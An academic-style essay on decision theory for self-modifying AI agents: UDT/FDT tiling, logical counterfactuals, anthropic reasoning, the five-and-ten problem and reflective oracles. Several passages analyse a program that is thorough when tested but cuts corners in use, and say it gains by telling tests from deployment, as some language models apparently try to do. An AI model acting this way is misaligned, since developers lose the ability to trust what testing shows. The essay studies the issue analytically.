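Under UDT 1.1, if utility depends only on outward behaviour, no policy that includes self-modification can be strictly better than every policy that does not. The proof compares two policies. Under the first, the agent rewrites itself on Monday so that it will refuse a blackmailer on Tuesday. Under the second, it only pretends to rewrite itself on Monday and refuses on Tuesday anyway. The two look the same to an outside observer, so they are equally good, and the agent could have chosen the second from the start.

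The assumption about outward behaviour limits the proof to problems that are fair in the sense described earlier, and it leaves out the cost of computation. A UDT agent might still rewrite itself to run faster or use less memory, but that doesn't give it a reason to change its decision rule. Yudkowsky and Soares are more cautious about FDT, saying that as far as they know it is stable in fair problems. They admit that fairness is hard to define. If someone runs a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does, the original always loses, even though the punishment depends only on behaviour.

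UDT 1.0 needs a further assumption. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice. It is told which time it is, but the second time it has no memory of the first. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing for a mixture. A UDT 1.0 agent chooses its response to each situation separately because the two look different. If it assigns probability g to pressing green in the other situation, its expected payoff in dollars is 10g for green and 5(1 − g) for red. It therefore presses red when g is below one third, and if it reasons the same way both times, it gets $5 instead of $10. Such an agent would prefer to become a UDT 1.1 agent.

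Versions of a program in a search tree could get stuck in the same way, since they run similar code in different situations and each may settle for a poor response because it expects the others to. Demski and colleagues rule this out by assuming that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's acts also looks at least as good when considered alone. With that assumption, UDT 1.0 tiles as well. They are not happy with the assumption, because it simply stipulates that the agent trusts its later decisions.

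The result for UDT 1.1 has a different weakness. The agent chooses everything in one huge calculation, so no earlier version has to rely on a later one whose decisions it cannot foresee. A real program can't plan for every situation in advance, and a successor is usually worth having because it will work out things that its parent could not. *Understanding Trust* calls its theorems sketches and later replaces the assumption about single acts with narrower ones. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a later unsigned draft, claims that one of these narrower assumptions need only hold up to an error that vanishes on average as the agent learns. In a project description, *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski also mentions a limited result for agents that use logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before working them out. None of this proves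 that a realistic UDT program would keep its decision rule.

### What would follow from an output the program does not give

Both FDT and UDT lack a method for working out what would follow if a fixed computation had given a different result. A deterministic program has only one output for a given input, so any other output is impossible, like 2 + 2 being 5. This problem of "logical counterfactuals" directly affects the choice of successor, because the agent must decide which predictions and other programs would change along with its choice.

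Soares and Fallenstein discuss two ways to make the idea precise, one of which uses a graph with a node for the agent's algorithm. Changing that node changes everything that depends on it, including any copies. But whoever draws the graph has to recognize the copies, which may be written in another programming language or deliberately disguised. Partial resemblance is even harder to handle. If an opponent does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise, the graph can include a random element that determines which it does. It is much less clear how to represent an opponent that only has a rough model of the agent. Two versions in a search tree might share a language model and differ in a few hundred lines of surrounding code, and no rule determines how much a change in one version's output should change the other's.

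The other approach replaces the graph with proofs. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looking for a proof that some available policy leads to each one, and adopts the first policy for which a proof exists. In Retro Blackmail, the outcomes are losing nothing, losing $100 million and losing $150 million. The agent cannot prove that paying leads to losing nothing. It refuses because it can prove that refusing does, since the blackmailer's simulation of it would refuse too.

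No computer can run this procedure in general, because it requires knowing whether a proof exists. It also has trouble with chance events, where no policy guarantees a single outcome. Worse, it can fail on very simple programs. Suppose a program always outputs "low", which is worth 1, and the procedure must identify which output would have been best: "high" (worth 3), "medium" (worth 2) or "low". The program never outputs "medium", so the statement "if it outputs medium, the result is 3" is logically true, because anything follows from a false premise. The procedure may then select "medium" as the best policy.

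An agent evaluating a successor it fully understands could make this mistake. Once the agent has proved that the successor will never do something, it can prove any claim about what would happen if the successor did. An agent that reasons about its own output faces a related problem.

On the podcast AXRP (2021), Vanessa Kosoy said that nobody had fully formalised UDT, and that her own approach, infra-Bayesianism, handles Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging. An infra-Bayesian agent plans for the worst case across a set of probability distributions instead of relying on a single one. If she is right, an agent may be able to get much of the benefit of UDT without first solving the problem of logical counterfactuals.

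### How early to choose

A UDT agent also needs a prior, the set of probabilities it held before observing anything, and the theory doesn't supply one. CDT and EDT agents can decide from their present beliefs (with causal information in the case of CDT). In *Coherent Care*, Demski argues for UDT over CDT and EDT but counts the need for a prior as a real drawback. One of the questions he leaves open is which mathematical truths the prior should include.

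In one version of counterfactual mugging, the predictor replaces the coin with a distant digit of π, asking for $100 if the digit is even and offering the prize if it is odd. An agent that uses the beliefs it had before calculating the digit gives each result a probability of one half and pays. If the digit is even, an agent whose prior already includes all of arithmetic knows this, sees no possible prize and refuses. An ideal reasoner with unlimited time could have a prior that includes every mathematical truth, but a bounded program learns such truths gradually, so it has to decide how much of what it has worked out to disregard.

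The prior also determines which predictors the agent takes seriously. Suppose someone asks the agent for $100 after a coin lands heads, without telling it what would have happened on tails. Let w be the agent's prior probability that being disposed to pay would have earned it $10,000 on tails, and v its prior probability that being disposed to refuse would have earned it the same sum. Paying is the better policy only if w − v exceeds 0.01. An agent that slightly overestimates w could therefore lose a great deal of money to people who merely claim to have tossed a coin.

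*Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* raises a similar worry. The essay accepts that UDT agents don't need to modify themselves, but asks what such an agent should do if the predictor keeps demanding more money over the same coin toss. Its author would refuse in some circumstances and pay in others. A UDT agent's answer depends on the probabilities its prior assigned to repeated demands, and tired programmers may not have chosen those probabilities sensibly.

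### Committing too soon

A standpoint that is too late loses the benefits of commitment, but one that is too early can lock in a mistake. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game in which a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. The human knows little about UDT except that it predicts people very well, so they write 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1. The agent gets less despite being the better predictor, because the human settled on a number without trying to predict the agent.

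This gives each player a reason to commit before it learns about the other. If both commit early, both may write 9 and get nothing. Suppose a root binds all its descendants to write 9 because it guesses that 80% of opponents will give way. It expects $7.20 a game, compared with $5 for writing 5. If only 30% give way and the rest always write 5, its descendants will earn $2.70 a game and will be unable to change their policy. The root of a self-improving program is usually its least capable version, so a binding choice made there forces every later version to follow that version's judgement.

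One remedy is a policy with an exception, such as "write 5 if most opponents turn out to insist on 5". An ideal UDT agent would include every worthwhile exception, but a bounded agent can only include exceptions for possibilities it has thought of. Some exceptions also defeat the purpose of committing, because they give opponents who would otherwise have given way a reason to insist on 5.

Demski suggests in *Coherent Care* that an agent's state could include a prior as well as its current beliefs, and that the prior could change when the agent acquires new concepts. He calls this a form of open-minded updatelessness. It would let a capable successor reconsider a policy that its ancestor chose in ignorance. But an agent that may revise its prior whenever it learns something could do so after seeing the coin land heads, and it would then keep the $100, as an EDT agent does. Nobody has yet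 shown how to separate revisions that correct an ancestor's ignorance from those that merely break its commitments.

| Theory | Successor it installs | Does it keep itself? | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | One-boxer if the predictor will read the successor, two-boxer if it has read the root | No | Pays in Retro Blackmail |
| EDT | One-boxer in both versions, and a refuser if it foresees Evidential Blackmail | No | Pays in Evidential Blackmail once the message arrives |
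| UDT 1.0 | One-boxer in both versions | Only if its separate choices fit together | Can settle for red in the button problem |
| UDT 1.1 | One-boxer in both versions | Yes, in fair problems and with unlimited computation | Depends on its prior and may commit too soon |
| FDT | One-boxer in both versions | Apparently, in fair problems | Has no general method for finding what depends on its output |

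## The view that a self-modifying agent does not know which copy it is

UDT and FDT lack a general method for working out what depends on an agent's choice. Some philosophers and computer scientists think that a causal agent can take one box without such a method, if it accounts for its uncertainty about which copy it is. A predictor that runs a program's code to find out what the program will do creates another run of it, and developers who test the program create many more. If all these runs look the same to the program, it cannot tell whether it is the run that collects the money or the run inside the predictor. Inside the predictor, its act causes the prediction, so even a causal agent has to take that effect into account.

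On this view, a self-modifying agent can keep causal decision theory (CDT) if it has the right self-locating beliefs. People disagree about whether suitable beliefs exist for every problem and whether anyone could sincerely hold them.

### A program that cannot remember its test

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) introduced the standard example, which needs no predictor, in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. An absent-minded driver comes to two exits that look the same and, at each, cannot remember whether he has already passed one. Turning off at the first exit is worth 0 to him, turning off at the second 4, and driving past both 1. As Arbital points out, only the driver's poor memory links the two decisions.

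A program faces the same problem if its developers run it once in a test and, if it passes, once in use. Suppose it keeps no memory between runs and cannot tell them apart. Quick work fails the test, and the program then achieves nothing. Thorough work passes. In use, quick work earns 4 and thorough work earns 1. If the program works thoroughly with probability p, there are three possible results:

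- it fails the test, with probability 1 − p, and earns 0
- it passes and then works quickly, with probability p(1 − p), and earns 4
- it passes and then works thoroughly, with probability p², and earns 1

The expected value is 4p(1 − p) + p², or 4p − 3p². Its slope is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3, so the ex ante optimal policy is to work thoroughly with probability 2/3. That policy has an expected value of 4/3, compared with 1 for always working thoroughly and 0 for always working quickly.

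A program that cannot randomise should always work thoroughly, but Piccione and Rubinstein noticed that an agent with a plan like this can want to abandon it, even though it has learned nothing new and still has the same goal. A program that expects to follow the plan expects to pass the test, so it thinks it is equally likely to be in the test or in use. Quick work then seems to be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, twice as much as keeping to the plan. But a program that is going to work quickly would never have passed the test, so it must be in the test now, where quick work is worth nothing.

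Randomising removes the conflict, provided the program correctly accounts for what its present choice controls. At p = 2/3, there is always one run in the test and on average two-thirds of a run in use. *Generalised Thirding* (GT) makes an agent's credence in being in a given situation proportional to the expected number of its runs in that situation, so the program's credence that it is in the test should be 1 ÷ (1 + 2/3) = 3/5. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, GT gives the thirder's answer.

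A CDT agent holds fixed what it will do in the other run. Its options are then worth:

- quick work: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6
- thorough work: 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6

The 2 in the second line is the expected value of passing the test, since the program then earns 4 one time in three and 1 two times in three. Because the options have equal expected value, the program has no reason to depart from its policy. Decision theorists call a policy *ratifiable* if it is causally optimal for an agent that expects to follow it.

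CDT agrees with the ex ante calculation because both depend on the sign of the same expression. For any p, working thoroughly instead of quickly gains 4 − 3p in the test and loses 3 in use. There is one run in the test for every p runs in use, so the weighted total is (4 − 3p) − 3p = 4 − 6p, which is the slope of the ex ante value. A CDT agent therefore prefers to be more thorough when p is below 2/3 and less thorough when p is above it.

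The program makes a mistake if it uses the credence of 3/5 and also assumes that its present choice determines what it does in the other run. It would then maximise 3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p), which is highest at p = 1/3, but that policy is worth only 1.

*The Absent-Minded Driver* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) replied to Piccione and Rubinstein that planning and acting involve different considerations but do not conflict. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) added that an absent-minded person's probabilities may change without any new information. The program is an example, since it knows beforehand that its first run will be a test, but once that run begins it is only 60% sure that the run is a test. *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) sorted the replies to their earlier paper. On one of the views it discusses, the driver controls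 only his present act and must take the rest as given, which is how a CDT agent reasons.

The test matters just as much once a program is in wide use, even though almost all of its runs are then real. Suppose that passing the test leads to 1,000 runs in use instead of one, and that the program cares about the total. At p = 2/3 it is now 99.85% sure that it is in use. But passing the test is now worth 2,000, so the small chance of being in the test affects the choice as much as before. The best policy is still to work thoroughly two times in three.

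### Inside the predictor

Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, gave an early version of his argument that someone facing Newcomb's problem may be a simulation run by the predictor. He had written a paper on the idea twenty years earlier, which the journal *Mind* rejected. He credits the computer scientist Scott Aaronson with describing it independently on a blog in 2005.

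Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, ask how far the idea can be generalised. They start with the usual case, in which a CDT agent with 50% credence that it is the simulation takes one box for an expected gain of $499,500. The prize is so large that a credence of 0.1% would be enough.

A CDT root that reasons like this will also choose different successors. If a predictor has already run the root's code, and the root thinks it is equally likely to be that run or the real agent, it installs a one-boxer instead of a two-boxer, for the same expected gain. In Retro Blackmail, where the blackmailer predicts the agent from its original code, such an agent would modify itself to refuse if its credence in being the blackmailer's simulation were above one in three. At a credence of 0.5, it expects refusing to be better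 by at least $25 million, whatever it thinks the other run will do.

A blackmailer might predict the agent's behavior by proving a theorem about its code, without running it. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with such a prediction anyway, because being a copy may depend only on how something behaves or functions.

A less accurate predictor brings in the dispute between halfers and thirders. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor that is right 75% of the time, so the expected payoff ex ante is $750,000 for one-boxing and $251,000 for two-boxing. The predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it decides at random whether to fill the opaque box. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. The agent therefore faces the choice once after heads and twice after tails, as in the Sleeping Beauty problem. The last column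 below gives the results if the transparent box holds $400,000 instead of $1,000.

| | Credence in being the simulation | Advantage of one-boxing, usual prizes | Advantage of one-boxing, $400,000 in the transparent box |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT with halfing | 1/4 | $249,250 | −$50,000 |
| CDT with thirding | 1/3 | $332,667 | $66,667 |
| Ex ante | – | $499,000 | $100,000 |

The dispute does not change the agent's choice with the usual prizes. But when the transparent box holds the larger sum, a CDT agent that takes the halfer position takes both boxes and averages $100,000 less than it would under the best policy.

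A halfer's choice can also depend on how the predictor's mistakes arise. Neal mentions a careless assistant who might introduce errors after an accurate simulation. Suppose the predictor always simulates the agent, but half the time the assistant replaces the result with a coin toss. The predictor is still right 75% of the time, but there are now always two runs, so halfers and thirders both give credence ½ to being the simulation. Both take one box even when the transparent box holds $400,000. Only the halfer's choice has changed, although the ex ante problem is the same.

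### Descendants and other partial copies

Neither a modified descendant nor a predictor with only a rough model of the agent is an exact copy of the agent. Cooper and colleagues call anything whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy a *dependant*. The *dependence function* F gives the dependant's policy for each policy the agent might have. If the agent takes one box with probability p, an exact copy has F(p) = p, while a predictor that is right 75% of the time fills the opaque box with probability F(p) = 0.25 + 0.5p.

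The same idea applies to a program and its child. Suppose developers test the parent but deploy a modified child. With probability 0.8 the child acts as its parent would, and otherwise it chooses at random. If the parent is thorough with probability p, the child is thorough with probability 0.8p + 0.1. The expected value is p × (4 − 3(0.8p + 0.1)), or 3.7p − 2.4p², so the best policy for the parent is to be thorough about 77% of the time. GT leads a CDT agent to this policy if it counts only the 80% of the child's runs in which the child acts as the parent would.

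| What the parent believes | How often it is thorough | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| It is certainly the one in the test | 100% | 1.30 |
| Every run of the child might be its own | 69% | 1.41 |
| 80% of the child's runs might be its own | 77% | 1.43 |

More complicated dependence may require several simulations. Cooper and colleagues work through a case in which Dorothea and her identical twin, Theodora, have robbed a bank, and each must decide whether to testify against the other. Theodora makes the decision twice, with no memory of the first time, and counts as silent only if she stays silent both times. Dorothea cares only about her own sentence, and her payoffs are:

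| | Theodora silent both times | Theodora testifies at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Dorothea silent | 3 | 0 |
| Dorothea testifies | 5 | 2 |

Let p be the probability that Dorothea stays silent. In one version, Theodora stays silent on each of two occasions with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. The probability would be the same if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea each time, followed the majority with probability 5/6, and did the opposite otherwise. There would then be six simulations and one real Dorothea, so GT gives Dorothea credence 1/7 in being the real one.

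With these beliefs, CDT accepts three policies for Dorothea. The first is to stay silent 88% of the time, which is the ex ante optimum and is worth about 2.19. The second is to always testify, which is worth 2.08. The third is to stay silent 36% of the time, which is worth 1.68 and is the worst policy she could have.

A finite number of simulations can reproduce a dependence function only if it can be written as a polynomial in the probabilities of the acts with no negative coefficients. In another version of the story, a drug makes Dorothea choose at random one time in five. Theodora's chance of staying silent both times equals the drugged Dorothea's chance of staying silent, 0.8p + 0.1. Theodora's chance on each occasion is the square root of that, which is not a polynomial. Cooper and colleagues show that simulations can still approximate any continuous dependence function as closely as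 desired, and that the best policies for the approximate problems approach the best policies for the real one.

Their more general method, *Generalised Generalised Thirding* (GGT), does not need explicit simulations. It relies on the fact that a CDT agent needs to know only how a small departure from its expected policy would change things. GGT gives each dependant a weight ρ and a rule τ that converts the agent's act into a policy for the dependant. If π is the policy the agent expects to follow and π′ is any other policy, these must satisfy, for small ε:

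- F(π + ε(π′ − π)) ≈ F(π) + ερ(τ(π′) − F(π))

The agent's credence in being a dependant is proportional to the dependant's weight, ρ, multiplied by the number of times the agent expects it to act. A dependant with a weight of 2 therefore counts as two copies. The weights are not unique, since a larger weight with a weaker effect leads to the same choice.

In the version with the drug, Dorothea's best policy is always to try to stay silent. With both weights set to 1, she gives credence 1/3 to being herself and 2/3 to being Theodora on one of the two occasions. By choosing silence, she loses 1.6 if she is herself and gains 1.2 if she is Theodora, so her average gain is 2/3 × 1.2 − 1/3 × 1.6, or about 0.27.

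Cooper and colleagues prove that this works whenever the dependence functions are differentiable. CDT with GGT accepts a policy exactly when no small shift towards any act would increase the policy's ex ante value. An ex ante optimal policy always meets this condition, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will find such a policy. If Dorothea expects always to testify in the first version, she has no reason to stop. UDT 1.0 agents in the button problem can similarly settle for red, because each agent's choice is reasonable given the other's.

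### Where the method fails

The method fails for some dependence functions that jump suddenly. Cooper and colleagues prove this for any theory of self-locating belief that meets two modest conditions. First, if an exact copy of the agent might exist, the agent must give some credence to being that copy and think that its act makes a difference there. Second, the agent must give no credence to situations that never occur.

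A version of Newcomb's problem with two predictors shows what goes wrong. Suppose each predictor runs its own simulation of the agent, and the opaque box is full if at least one predictor expects the agent to take one box. The best policy is to take one box with probability 0.9995. Under this policy, there is a small chance that one simulation takes both boxes, in which case the other's choice determines whether the opaque box is full. That chance gives a CDT agent just enough reason to follow the policy.

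Suppose instead that each predictor reads the code and predicts one-boxing only if the agent is certain to one-box. The best policy is then to one-box with certainty. But an agent that expects to follow this policy thinks that, if it is inside one predictor, the other will ensure that the box is full anyway. Its choice therefore seems to matter only if it is the real agent, in which case taking both boxes gains $1,000. If it has any credence in being real, it takes both boxes, and the box is empty.

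The proofs also assume that different runs randomise independently. Cooper and colleagues show why with a game in which the agent may pay $1 for one of two boxes or decline. A predictor simulates the agent and puts $3 in the box that the simulation doesn't take, or in a random box if the simulation declines. If the two runs randomise separately, the best policy is to pick a box at random, which gains 50 cents on average, and CDT with GT also recommends this policy.

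If the simulated and real runs share the same random numbers, any box the agent buys will be empty, so it should decline. But a CDT agent with any credence in being real will buy a box and lose $1, because whatever it believes about the simulation, the box that the simulation is less likely to take seems worth at least 50 cents more than it costs.

This limits the method's use for software, because developers often fix a program's random numbers to make tests repeatable. The program in the driver example would then do the same thing in the test and in use. Its best policy would be to always work thoroughly, and it would again assign quick work a value of 2.

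### Deciding without anthropic probabilities

In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) tries to find the right decision without settling the dispute between halfers and thirders. His *anthropic decision theory* uses only what both sides accept, including the probability of each possible world as an outsider would judge it, the agent's utility function and the fact that the copies are identical. For non-identical copies, it relies on "self-confirming linkings", which are beliefs about how the agents' decisions are related that become true if the agents hold them. Armstrong regards the theory as a version of UDT and FDT for anthropic problems. He recommends it for the gains it makes possible, without claiming it is the ideal theory of rational choice.

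According to Armstrong, an EDT agent that halves will generally make the same decisions as a CDT agent that thirds, so one cannot infer either its decision theory or its probabilities from its behaviour. The program with a test and a use, for which the ex ante optimum is to be thorough 67% of the time, gives this result:

| | Thirding | Halfing |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Thorough 67% of the time, worth 1.33 | Thorough 74% of the time, worth 1.32 |
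| EDT | Thorough 53% of the time, worth 1.28 | Thorough 67% of the time, worth 1.33 |

An EDT agent treats its choice as evidence about what it does in other runs, so its calculation already includes those runs. If it also gives extra credence to worlds with more runs, it counts the runs twice. A CDT agent considers one run at a time, so it needs the extra credence to account for the others.

Armstrong also argues that the right decision depends on how much the copies care about each other. Suppose a coin toss determines whether developers run one copy of a program or two, and each copy may buy Beauty's 60-cent ticket, which is worth $1 if there are two. If the copies want the highest total winnings, they should buy, because the expected total gain is 10 cents, as it was for Beauty. If they want the highest average winnings per copy, they should decline, because the expected average loss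 is 10 cents. Some philosophers defend thirding by showing that an agent with other credences would accept losing bets, but Armstrong replies that these arguments rely on hidden assumptions about how copies value each other's winnings.

### Creating the uncertainty on purpose

Anyone with an agent's source code can make it unsure whether it is in a simulation. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) examines whether this could help AI agents cooperate. Two agents watch a simulation of themselves playing the Prisoner's Dilemma and then play it for real. If the simulated agents have nothing to watch, the real agents know they are real because they have just seen a simulation, so they defect.

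Kovarik and colleagues solve this by letting the simulated agents watch a simulation too, and so on, with a small chance at each level that the device will not run another. An agent that has watched several simulations then cannot tell whether it is real or in a simulation that other agents are watching. If that chance is 1%, the agent's credence that it is real is 1% under GT, however many simulations it has seen.

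Suppose the payoffs are 2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 3 for defecting against a cooperator. Both agents cooperate unless a simulation has shown someone defecting. An agent that defects then gains 1 if it is real, but loses 1 if it is in a simulation, because all the later agents defect. The average loss from defecting is 0.98, so both agents cooperate. Kovarik and colleagues prove that the game is equivalent to one that the agents repeat indefinitely. But as in repeated games, an agent can also force the other into an unfair arrangement by threatening to defect.

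Developers who test a single program face a similar difficulty, because the test affects what the program does in use only if the program cannot tell testing from use. If the program in the driver example could tell which run it was in, it would work thoroughly in the test and quickly in use, and would earn 4 instead of 4/3. It therefore has a strong reason to look for clues, and some language models do guess when developers are testing them.

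### Does uncertainty about who one is rescue CDT?

Critics point out that the argument depends on the simulation caring about the real agent. A selfish agent with credence ½ in being real expects to get $500 more by taking both boxes than by taking one, since it gets nothing either way if it is the simulation. Neal avoids this problem by supposing that the simulation sympathises with the real person, or that the person was going to give the money to charity.

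The assumption that a simulated agent cares about the real outcome may be easier to defend for software. If a program's only goal is to fix a particular bug, every run has the same goal, so a simulated run has a reason to help the real one. Kovarik and colleagues explicitly assume that their simulated agents care only about the real outcome. But the argument then depends on the program's goals, while critics of CDT think that even a selfish agent should take one box.

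The Prisoner's Dilemma between copies is harder for defenders of CDT because each player is selfish by definition, and defecting earns the agent more whichever copy it is. Cooper and colleagues can recommend cooperation because Dorothea still cares about her own sentence when she supposes that she is a simulation inside Theodora. With the payoffs above and 0 for cooperating against a defector, an agent that gives equal credence to being itself and being inside its opponent expects to gain ½ × 2 − ½ × 1 = 0.5 by cooperating. But this agent has to believe that it may be the process that decides its opponent's move and still want its opponent to lose, whereas a selfish agent that really thought it was the other player would want that player to win.

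Agents may also know which copy they are and still make closely correlated choices, as two copies wearing different coloured hats might. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty for twins with different coloured shoes. If each twin gives credence only to being someone who sees what she sees, CDT may reject the ex ante optimal policy. They therefore allow an agent to give credence to being a dependant with different observations. This preserves the theorem, but an agent looking at red shoes can hardly believe that it may be someone looking at blue ones. The problem is serious because Cooper and colleagues want beliefs that justify good policies, and these credences seem to have no basis except that they give the desired answer.

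GGT also doesn't distinguish a simulation from any other correlation. If a predictor looks at an agent's genes, and the agent thinks its policy is evidence about those genes, the prediction counts as a dependant. An agent using CDT with GGT will then take one box. By the same reasoning, CDT with GGT could imply that someone in the smoking lesion problem shouldn't smoke, if that person regards smoking as evidence of the lesion. It would then lose one of the main advantages CDT is supposed to have over EDT. FDT does not have this problem.

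When an agent modifies itself, one can also object that a descendant with different code is a different program. Dependence functions answer this in principle, since a child that behaves like its parent 80% of the time can count as a partial copy. But Cooper and colleagues take the dependence function as given. Finding it means working out how a descendant's policy would differ if the agent's policy did, which is much the same problem as logical counterfactuals in FDT. A parent also causes some of its child's behaviour by writing its code, and it can take that into account without any doubt about which agent it is. Self-locating beliefs could matter only for what the two share that the parent did not cause, such as the language model both use.

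The search procedure gives the view less support, because it has access to the whole tree and can distinguish its decisions. A predictor could still simulate the entire search, including its records, which would give the simulated procedure the same information as the real one. But the procedure in the Huxley-Gödel Machine follows a fixed rule and has no beliefs about where it is, so this would matter only for a more sophisticated search.

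The view is more plausible for node agents. They do not see the tree, and a task in a test may look exactly like one in use, though their code may contain clues. Even without clues, a node agent has a reason to act differently only if it cares what happens after its present task, such as which version the search finally returns. If it cares only about completing that task, its best choice is the same in a test and in use.

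## Predicting one's own later choices

Choosing a successor can be hard even for an agent that knows exactly which copy it is and faces no predictor. The value of the choice depends on what the agent and its successors decide later, so the agent has to forecast the results of reasoning it hasn't finished. Demski and Garrabrant think Newcomb's problem is difficult for almost the same reason, because an outside predictor raises a difficulty that an agent can already face when it predicts itself. On this view, the most fundamental obstacle to choosing a successor is logical self-reference, which remains even in an environment without predictors or copies.

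### Whether a deliberating agent can predict its own choice

The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi held that an agent cannot assign probabilities to the acts it is choosing between. One of their arguments treats a probability as a rate at which someone would bet. Suppose an agent can install successor A, worth 10 to it, or successor B, worth 9, and someone offers it a ticket that pays 5 if it installs B. The agent should buy the ticket at any price below 4, because it can then install B and end with more than 10. It would also pay up to 5 for a similar ticket on A. Dividing these prices by the payout gives betting rates of 0.8 and 1, which add up to 1.8, so they measure what the agent could gain by making each ticket pay and can't be probabilities.

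Levi also argued that an option is not open to an agent that is certain it will not take it. An agent that is sure of its own values and rationality is certain it will not take any option except the best one. Only the best option would then be open, and a rule for choosing would have no other options to rule out.

Wlodek Rabinowicz and Alan Hájek reject Spohn and Levi's conclusion. One reply to the betting argument is that a bet large enough to change a choice is a bad way to measure a belief about it. If the tickets pay 0.5 instead of 5, the agent will buy one on A at any price below 0.5 and refuse one on B at any price, which is how someone certain of installing A would bet. James Joyce adds that causal decision theory (CDT) needs probabilities for the agent's own choices. A CDT agent's confidence that the opaque box is full depends on how confident it is that it will take one box. Joyce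 also thinks an agent may believe, without any prior evidence, that it will perform an act, because a belief that comes from a decision makes itself true.

Under Spohn and Levi's position, an agent can still forecast its successors' later acts, because those acts are not among its present options. The forecast must leave out the agent's present choice, which is difficult if the agent and the successor run the same code. If the agent concludes that any program with this code prefers A to B, it has forecast its own choice along with its successor's.

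On the opposing position, one set of probabilities covers both choices, and this fails when the agent is too certain of what it will choose. If it is certain that it won't install B, the probability of any result given that it installs B is 0/0, so it has no basis for comparing B with A.

### The five-and-ten problem

Proofs can lead to a worse result than an undefined probability. In the *five-and-ten problem*, an agent can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that knows its own source code and that of its world, which pays out whatever amount the agent takes. The agent spends a long time looking for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

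Let S be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0". It seems impossible to prove S, but with enough time the agent always finds a proof.

1. Suppose S is provable. The agent will find the proof and, because 5 is more than 0, take the $5.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
3. It does not take the $10, so the second half is true as well, because a conditional with a false "if" part is true whatever follows.
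4. Therefore, if S is provable, S is true. The agent can prove this by working through steps 1 to 3.
5. By Löb's theorem, a theory that proves "if S is provable, S is true" also proves S. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

S is true, so the agent has made no error in logic. Its mistake is to use S as information about what the $10 is worth, even though the second half of S holds only because the agent won't take the $10. Thinking for longer won't correct this, because that is how the agent reaches the proof.

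The example depends partly on the agent's default, since only a proof in favour of the $5 can change what it does. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that accepts any proof about both options and looks for short proofs first. This agent takes the $10, because it can easily prove that each option pays its face value. But replacing the world's program with an equivalent one that is harder to analyse makes that proof longer while hardly changing the spurious one, so the agent may find the spurious proof first.

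Choosing a successor is a case of this kind, because a genuine proof of a successor's value has to account for everything the successor will do, while a spurious proof that "if the agent installs the successor, the result is worth nothing" could leave all of that out. An agent that found the spurious proof would keep its old code, and the conditional would then be true because the agent never installs the successor.

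### Repairs and what they cost

Adding a little uncertainty is not enough. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still make the same mistake when it reasons about that case. Uncertainty about its hardware ensures that the conditional probabilities are defined, but they may still be absurd. For example, an agent may take $1 instead of $100 because it thinks only a cosmic ray could make it take the $100.

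A second repair is *epsilon-exploration*, in which the agent takes every act with some small probability and learns from the results. The agent must not foresee when it will explore, or it could treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that whenever the agent becomes too sure which act it will take, it should take a different one.

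An agent that relies on proofs can follow a similar rule by performing an act as soon as it proves that it won't perform it. If its axioms are sound, it never finds such a proof, because finding one would make the conclusion false. The argument for S then fails at step 1, provided the agent applies this rule before any other. A proof of S would let it prove that it won't take the $10, so it would take the $10. The drawback is that the agent can't know its choice before making it, which is close to what Levi and Spohn thought deliberation required.

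Exploration can also mislead an agent when others predict its behavior. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, someone applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read the applicant's source code. The interviewer might still hire an applicant that would steal only as a rare, random experiment, so exploring makes stealing look worthwhile. But the interviewer would reject an applicant with a settled policy of stealing.

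Exploring with successors is also hard to undo. An agent that installs a random successor with probability 1% at each handover has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 handovers, and that successor might not hand control back. A search procedure that keeps every version can explore with less risk. It can also find out what B scores by running B, without asking what would follow if its own code had given a different output. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, anyone who can try different agents in the same problem has already separated the agent from the rest of the world. An agent inside the problem has to make that separation itself.

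### Reflective oracles

The repairs so far keep an agent from becoming too certain of its own action. Another approach lets programs make queries about themselves and one another but restricts the answers they can receive. They can't simply run each other's code, because two programs that each try to predict the other this way will never finish.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, describe an imaginary device that any program can consult. The program names a program M, which may be itself, and a number p, and asks whether M returns 1 with a probability above p. M may consult the same oracle. The oracle must follow three rules:

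- if the probability is above p, it answers yes
- if the probability is below p, it answers no
- if the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random, with any odds

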